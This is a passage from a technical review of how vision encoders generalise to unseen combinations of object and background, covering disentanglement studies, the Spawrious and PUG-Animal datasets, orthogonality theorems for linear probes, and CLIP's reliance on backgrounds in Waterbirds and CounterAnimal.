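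Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested encoders. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, including autoencoders with and without weak supervision, ordinary supervised networks, and networks pretrained on ImageNet. Each model had to report the value of every factor in an image. The score for a factor $j$ is

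$$R_j^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_j$ is the mean squared error and $\sigma_j^2$ the variance of the factor. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores about 0.

Besides dSprites and Shapes3D, Schott and colleagues used MPI3D, photographs of objects on a robot arm, and CelebGlow, generated faces that vary in age, smile and hair colour. They compared a random split of the images with three systematic splits, in which the test images had new combinations of values seen in training, new values between those seen, or new values outside the range seen. They trained on about 30% of the images.

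Scores fell on the systematic splits, most of all on MPI3D, and no approach did well on all of them. For new combinations, though, scores fell only slightly on CelebGlow, and many models did fairly well on Shapes3D. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot.

In MPI3D, the arm has 40 positions on each of two axes. In the split for new combinations, every training image has the arm in one of the first six positions on at least one axis. For example, training includes positions (20, 3) and (3, 20), and the test includes (20, 20). This split is severe because the test set contains $(34/40)^2$, or 72%, of all images, while Madan and colleagues withheld one sixth of the cells on iLab-2M. The MPI3D split also never separates an object's shape from a context, so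 it tests whether networks can recombine factors in general and gives little evidence of how well they would recognise a known object on another background.

More encouragingly for classification, when one factor took a new value, the models still predicted the other factors nearly as well on average as on the random split, though their performance varied more. The errors were mostly in the new factor itself, for which the models tended to predict values close to the training average. But the factors in these splits were independent during training, so a network gained nothing by inferring one from another. This result may not hold when category and context are correlated.

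### Why the disentanglement scores did not help

Across the autoencoders and other disentanglement methods in this study, higher disentanglement scores were associated with better predictions (correlation of 0.63), but these models did worse overall than ordinary supervised networks.

Schott and colleagues tested whether the readout, the small network that predicts the factors from the codes, caused the errors. They gave it the true factors as input, in some runs with the signs reversed, and it scored at least 0.996 on every split, so it would have succeeded if the codes had stayed disentangled on the test images. Montero and colleagues' decoder failed even with perfect codes because it had to combine the factors into a picture, whereas the readout only has to pass each factor on.

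An encoder can produce perfect codes on the training cells and wrong ones elsewhere. Let $a = 1$ for a waterbird and $b = 1$ for a land background, with 0 for the alternatives, and withhold waterbirds on land. Compare the correct category code, $a$, with the code $a(1 - b)$:

| Image | $a$ | $b$ | $a(1-b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Landbird on land | 0 | 1 | 0 |
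| Waterbird on land (withheld) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two codes are identical on all the training images, so no score or penalty computed from their values on those images can distinguish them. On the withheld combination, the second code classifies a waterbird as a landbird. Mathematical guarantees for weakly supervised methods don't cover withheld combinations either, because they hold only for the training distribution, as Schott and colleagues point out.

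This may also explain the positive correlation of 0.63. Schott and colleagues computed those disentanglement scores from the codes of training and test images together, so codes that failed on new combinations would have lowered the score. Madan and colleagues' specialisation score also uses data from the withheld combinations if its grid includes those cells. Such scores can help explain a failure after the test, but a developer who has no images of the withheld combination can't compute them.

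### Object slots and a grid of dogs

*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that Slot Attention solved excluded-range conditions that had been hard for earlier models. Slot Attention represents an image as several vectors, called slots, each meant to represent one object. This suggests that the architecture can matter more than how independent the codes are.

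For backgrounds, the closest equivalent to these tests is the many-to-many part of Spawrious, the dataset of AI-generated dogs. Each version is a grid of four breeds and four landscapes:

| | Landscapes 1 and 2 | Landscapes 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Breeds A and B | Training | Withheld |
| Breeds C and D | Withheld | Training |

Training uses 8 of the 16 combinations of breed and landscape. In these, each landscape rules out half of the breeds, so it gives one bit of information about the breed, as in the 18-cell version of iLab-2M. A classifier could use the landscape to narrow the breed to two and the dog's appearance to choose between them. It would classify every training image correctly but misclassify every test image, because the test images show each landscape with the other two breeds.

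In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, models trained with ordinary ERM still classified about half of their worst group correctly on the two harder versions, so they did not rely entirely on this shortcut, although the labels allow it.

SupER outperformed AutoBackSwap on the hardest version even though it splits its representation only after a shared encoder, so a late split can still work well on withheld combinations. But SupER's second head predicts the breed rather than the landscape, and the method also benefited from CLIP and from tuning on images from the test groups. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that a context head can harm a shared backbone.

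The arrangement of the missing cells may matter as well as their number. In the iLab-2M grid shown earlier, overlapping viewpoints connect all six categories, whereas in Spawrious the two pairs of breeds have no landscape in common. Madan and colleagues left such uneven arrangements to later work.

Their comparison of shared and separate networks would be easy to repeat on Spawrious by training one network to predict only the breed and another to predict both breed and landscape. This would test whether sharing a backbone hurts performance as much with backgrounds, which don't change the object's appearance, as it does with viewpoints.

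## Whether generalising to new combinations requires orthogonal features

DecAug and JSE impose orthogonality between category and context in the hope that a classifier will then cope better when the context changes. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) instead assumed that a classifier already handles every combination of familiar concepts, and asked what its features must then look like. They proved that, under certain assumptions, each concept must move the features in its own direction, orthogonal to the others. Exact orthogonality depends on one assumption that is much stricter than correct classification.

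### Three requirements

The theory considers a trained encoder and images that each show a combination of $k$ concepts, such as category and context. The encoder maps each combination to one point in feature space. In the main theorem, every concept has two values. For each concept, a linear probe learns to predict the value from the points for only some of the combinations, using gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. With category and context, any three of the four combinations form a valid training set.

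Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some region of feature space exists where the probes would jointly predict it.
- **Transferability:** probes trained on any valid training set classify all combinations correctly, including the missing ones.
- **Stability:** probes trained on any two valid training sets give every input the same probabilities.

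If all three hold, the features must satisfy

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (u_{i,1} - u_{i,0})^\top (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) = 0 \;\text{ for } i \neq j$$

where $c_i$ is the value of concept $i$ in combination $c$. The first condition makes the features a sum of one vector per concept, so a change of background shifts the features of every bird by the same amount. The second makes the shifts for different concepts orthogonal. Two values of one concept, such as red and blue, need not have orthogonal vectors.

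The theorem covers two kinds of training set. One contains $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations, just over half. The other contains only $k + 1$, made up of one combination and the $k$ others that each differ from it in a single concept. With two concepts, both kinds contain three of the four combinations. With ten, they contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

### A probe trained on three cells

A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong when the features are not orthogonal. Landbirds on water are at $(0, 0)$. Changing landbird to waterbird moves the point by $(1, 0)$, and changing water to land moves it by some vector $v$. The category probe trains on three of the four combinations, with waterbirds on land withheld.

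Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the probe with the largest margin. Its boundary runs halfway between the waterbird point and the nearest point on the line segment joining the two landbird points. If we scale the probe so that these nearest points score +1 and −1, the results are:

| Background shift $v$ | Waterbird on land lies at | Boundary | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
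| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Vertical, at 0.5 | +1 | Waterbird |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.6) | Vertical, at 0.5 | −0.6 | Landbird (wrong) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (1.8, 0.6) | Tilted by 53 degrees | +1 | Waterbird |

In the second row, the new background moves the waterbird back across the boundary. A linear probe with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ is unaffected by the background and separates the birds in all four cells. But its margin on the training cells is only 0.3, against 0.5 for the vertical boundary, so training favours the vertical one.

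The third row gives the right answer only because of which cell is missing. If waterbirds on water were missing instead, the boundary would be vertical at 1.3 and the probe would misclassify them as landbirds. If landbirds on land were missing, the boundary would be vertical at 0.5 and the probe would misclassify them as waterbirds. The layout therefore violates stability and, over all the valid training sets, transferability.

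With smaller deviations from a right angle, both probes still classify the missing cell correctly. If the two shifts are equally long, this holds at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees, whichever cell is missing. The boundary still changes with the missing cell unless the angle is exactly 90 degrees. So classifying new combinations correctly doesn't require orthogonal features, at least in this example. Stability does require them, but Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice.

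The tolerance shrinks when the context moves the features further than the category does. If the background shift is $L$ times as long as the bird shift, the category probe starts to fail for some missing cells once the absolute cosine between the shifts exceeds $1/(2L)$. At $L = 5$ the limit is 0.1, so the shifts must be within about six degrees of perpendicular. Near-orthogonality could therefore matter a lot when the category is subtle and the background is conspicuous.

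### Why the requirements lead to a right angle

The proof relies on training sets in which one class has a single example. When waterbirds on land are missing, waterbirds on water are the only example of their class, so they must be its nearest point to the decision boundary and score exactly +1. Each combination of bird and background is the only example of its bird class in some valid training set. Stability requires the probe to be the same for all of these sets, so every waterbird scores +1 and every landbird −1, whatever the background. The same argument applies to the context probe.

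The shortest line between the two classes gives the direction of the probe. On the landbird side, this line could end at a mixture of the two landbird cells. Uselis and colleagues compare it with the shortest line in another training set, which has only one landbird example. The two lines have the same length and direction, but any mixing would change the context score in opposite ways along them. So neither line can end at a mixture, and each must join a waterbird and a landbird on the same background.

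With category weights $w$, changing the bird moves the features by $2w/\|w\|^2$ on either background, so the features are additive. Changing the background leaves the bird's score the same, so it must move the features in a direction perpendicular to $w$.

These comparisons need probes on a common scale. On separable data, gradient descent keeps increasing the norm of the weights, which pushes all the probabilities towards 0 or 1. After very long training, the raw probabilities would therefore hide the differences that the proof depends on.

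### The converse and the number of dimensions

The converse also holds for two-valued concepts. If the features are additive and the shifts orthogonal, every valid training set gives the same probes, and these classify every combination correctly. A concept's two classes are closest at pairs of combinations that differ only in that concept, because a difference in any other concept adds an orthogonal shift, which increases the distance by Pythagoras' theorem. A training set therefore needs only one such pair per concept to give these probes. Any set with more than half of the combinations contains such a pair for every concept, and the sets of $k + 1$ contain them by design.

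If the features are additive but not orthogonal, someone who knows this can still find a correct probe. In the second row of the example, the missing point equals

$$(1, 0) + (-0.8, 0.6) - (0, 0) = (0.2, 0.6)$$

so one can compute it from the three known cells and add it to the training set. The max-margin probe for all four points ignores the background. This is a version of recombining images that works on features, and it removes the need for orthogonality, but it needs context labels and features that really do add.

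Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear probes for $k$ concepts need at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each concept has. In two dimensions, for example, three linear probes divide the plane into at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three two-valued concepts. In their experiments with freely adjustable points, ordinary cross-entropy came close to this minimum, while a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question needed about twice as many dimensions. The minimum for a bird and its background is two dimensions, and even the smaller CLIP models output 512. Too few dimensions is therefore an unlikely reason for such a model to fail on waterbirds on land.

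### Why an orthogonality penalty may not be enough

The theorem takes the encoder as given and retrains only the probes. DecAug and similar methods also train the encoder on the incomplete set of combinations, and an encoder that is perfect on those can still be wrong on the missing one, even with an orthogonality penalty. If the three training combinations are encoded at $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the penalty on them is zero, but the encoder might still place waterbirds on land at $(0.3, 1)$, where the probe classifies them as landbirds. The theorem requires additivity and orthogonality over all four combinations, so it describes a successful encoder without giving a way to train one.

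Accurate probes do not by themselves imply additive features. Uselis and colleagues construct examples in which linear probes classify every combination correctly, although a sum of one vector per concept explains as little as 32% of the variance. Some points in these examples lie so close to the decision boundaries that a slight change in the probe could misclassify them, and the stability condition rules out such layouts.

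### PUG-Animal and the survey of trained models

Measuring how close real encoders come to meeting these conditions requires images of every combination. *PUG* (2023) provides them for animals and backgrounds. Its PUG: Animals dataset, or PUG-Animal, contains 215,040 images made with a video-game engine, showing 70 animals on 64 backgrounds in three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations. The same 3D model of an elephant appears on a road and in a museum, so if a classifier recognises it only on the road, the background is responsible.

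The dataset can test both new backgrounds and withheld combinations. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 backgrounds classified 80% of the animals correctly on the other 14. *PUG* reports that also showing some of the animals on all 64 backgrounds during training lowered accuracy for the remaining animals. A likely reason is that the 14 backgrounds now occurred in training with only a few animals, so the network could learn to predict those animals from the background. A network may therefore do worse on a familiar background with a misleading association than on a new one.

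Uselis and colleagues used 68 of the animals, three textures and one camera orientation, which leaves 39,168 combinations. They also used dSprites and MPI3D, familiar from the grid tests of networks trained from scratch. They examined three families of pretrained encoders: CLIP; SigLIP, which also learns from images and captions but with a different loss; and DINO, which learns from images alone. For each value of each concept they averaged the features of all images with that value, then measured how well sums of these averages reproduced the features:

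$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \|z_c - \sum_i u_{i,c_i}\|^2}{\sum_c \|z_c - \bar z\|^2}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the mean feature vector. Before computing $R^2$, they kept only the directions that the probes use and rescaled them to equal variance, so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score. The results were:

| | Pretrained encoders | Randomly initialised network |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of the additive model | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
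| Average absolute cosine between concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

The additive model therefore leaves about half of the variance unexplained. The directions of different concepts are much closer to orthogonal than those of values of the same concept, which have cosines of 0.53 to 0.55. But two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so the average of 0.1 between different concepts is less remarkable than the comparison with the random network's 0.32 suggests. Some pairs of animals and backgrounds may also have cosines much larger than the average.

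Encoders with a higher $R^2$ also classified unseen combinations more accurately. The linear probes were trained on 10% of the combinations and tested on another 10%. Not all of these tests involved a new pairing of animal and background, because each pairing comes in nine versions that differ in size and texture. If the 10% was a random sample, the probe had already trained on the same animal and background in about 57% of the test cases. But the correlation persisted at other training fractions. At 1%, over 90% of the test cases would involve a new pairing, so repeated pairings probably don't explain the correlation.

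The correlation still doesn't show that additivity causes generalisation, since better training data or a larger model could improve both. The probes were also trained on a fairly even sample in which each animal would appear on about 39 of the 64 backgrounds, so there was little spurious correlation to learn. And like the disentanglement scores in the grid tests, $R^2$ can't predict a failure in advance, because computing it requires images of the unseen combinations.

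### Variety of combinations and amount of data

If additive and orthogonal features are useful, the training data may be a more reliable way to get them than a penalty. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights to predict two concepts, such as shape and colour. They varied how many of the possible combinations appeared in training and observed three phases:

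| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | About chance | Poor; even a probe trained on all combinations scores below 80% |
| 25–75% | 60–80% | A probe trained on all combinations reads both concepts, but the features are only partly additive |
| Over 75% | Above 90% on most datasets | Additive ($R^2$ above 0.8) and nearly orthogonal |

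The loss had no term encouraging orthogonality, but the features became more orthogonal as the networks were trained on more combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations rose as well. As in the earlier grid tests, adding combinations also weakens the correlation between the two concepts, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from variety itself. The accuracies are also inflated, because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network.

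In contrast, more images of the same combinations hardly helped. With up to four times as many, accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. But this experiment was unusually hard, because each concept had three values and every shape had its own colour. As with birds that have only one background, the network could not have learned which label referred to shape, however many extra images it was trained on.

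The same paper proves that, with suitably additive features, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that handles all the others. The proof requires the concept vectors to be linearly independent, apart from one unavoidable overlap, but not orthogonal. The arrangement of the combinations also matters. Two combinations per breed are not enough in the many-to-many part of Spawrious, where the two pairs of breeds have no landscape in common. Additivity lets us work out how the landscapes seen with one pair differ from each other, but not how they differ from those seen with the other pair.

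Uselis and colleagues also applied this approach to pretrained encoders in 2025, estimating the concept vectors from two combinations per value. On PUG-Animal, every encoder identified the background of unseen combinations with over 90% accuracy. Pretraining clearly helped compared with starting from random weights, but no encoder was perfect on all concepts. All improved when their probes were trained on more combinations. A large pretraining dataset can still lack the necessary variety. In LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned images, many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple", occur rarely or never.

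### Pretrained models on unusual backgrounds

The training data of large pretrained models contains far more combinations than Waterbirds does, but these models still rely on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, the figures were 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Other papers report lower worst-group accuracies for CLIP without further training, as low as 31.5% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments. The models and prompts probably differ, so no single figure describes CLIP's reliance on backgrounds.

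Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) test this with real photographs in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, compares animals on common backgrounds, such as polar bears on ice, with the same kinds of animal on plausible but unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. They built it because earlier test sets targeted the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet, which could make CLIP look more robust than it is. CLIP models with different architectures and training data all lost accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, while Wang and colleagues found only a limited effect on ImageNet models. Larger models and better training data reduced the drop in accuracy.

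Later work disputes how much of this loss comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that background cues cannot be the only cause for some CLIP models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that CounterAnimal groups its images by accuracy, which partly separates easy images from hard ones. It tests 18 versions of CLIP on a more controlled new dataset, COVAR. The choice of test may also explain why *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, with larger versions doing better. CounterAnimal is still used, for instance in *SwordBench* (2026), but an accuracy gap on it is best read as an upper estimate of how much a model relies on the background.

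Removing the background is a more direct measure, and it can help one model and harm another. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) tested LLaVA and InternVL, two models that answer questions about images. Without the background, LLaVA's accuracy at naming the object rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL's fell from 91% to 76%. Both models could also name the scene from the object alone more than half the time. An object therefore carries information about its usual context even without the background, which limits how completely any method can separate the two. Researchers are still building harder tests, such as the 4,698 questions about deliberately counterintuitive images in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026).

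Zaazou and Thomas provide the most useful evidence on whether additive features protect against unusual backgrounds. With encoders of the same size, their additivity score, the cosine between a composite image's features and the sum of its parts' features, was 0.66 for DINOv2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2. Yet on Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 was not consistently more robust than CLIP:

| | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
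|---|---|---|
| Additivity score | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Worst-group accuracy without training, per cent | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Linear probe, 95% of birds on usual background | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Linear probe, 100% of birds on usual background | 24.5 | 21.9 |

This does not contradict the theorem. A cosine of 0.91 still leaves a remainder about 40% as long as the whole feature vector, which could easily exceed the small difference between a waterbird and a landbird. The theorem also does not apply to the last row, because that row's training set has only two cells, which differ in both bird and background.

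Even perfectly additive and orthogonal features would not be enough to generalise to new combinations if training contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The max-margin probe then points along the sum of the bird shift (from landbird to waterbird) and the background shift (from land to water), so it classifies a waterbird on land correctly only if the bird shift is longer. The worst-group accuracies of 22% to 25% suggest that, for many images, the background moves the features further than the type of bird does.

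The same problem was worse when Zaazou and Thomas trained probes to classify people's gender from photographs that placed every woman in a kitchen and every man on a construction site. Worst-group accuracy was 5.3% with CLIP's original features. It rose to 74.7% after they retrained the encoder to give each person the same features on any background, although the probe's training set still contained no exceptions. The retraining made features shift less when the background changed, so the probe could rely on the background less, and it did this without an added orthogonality constraint.
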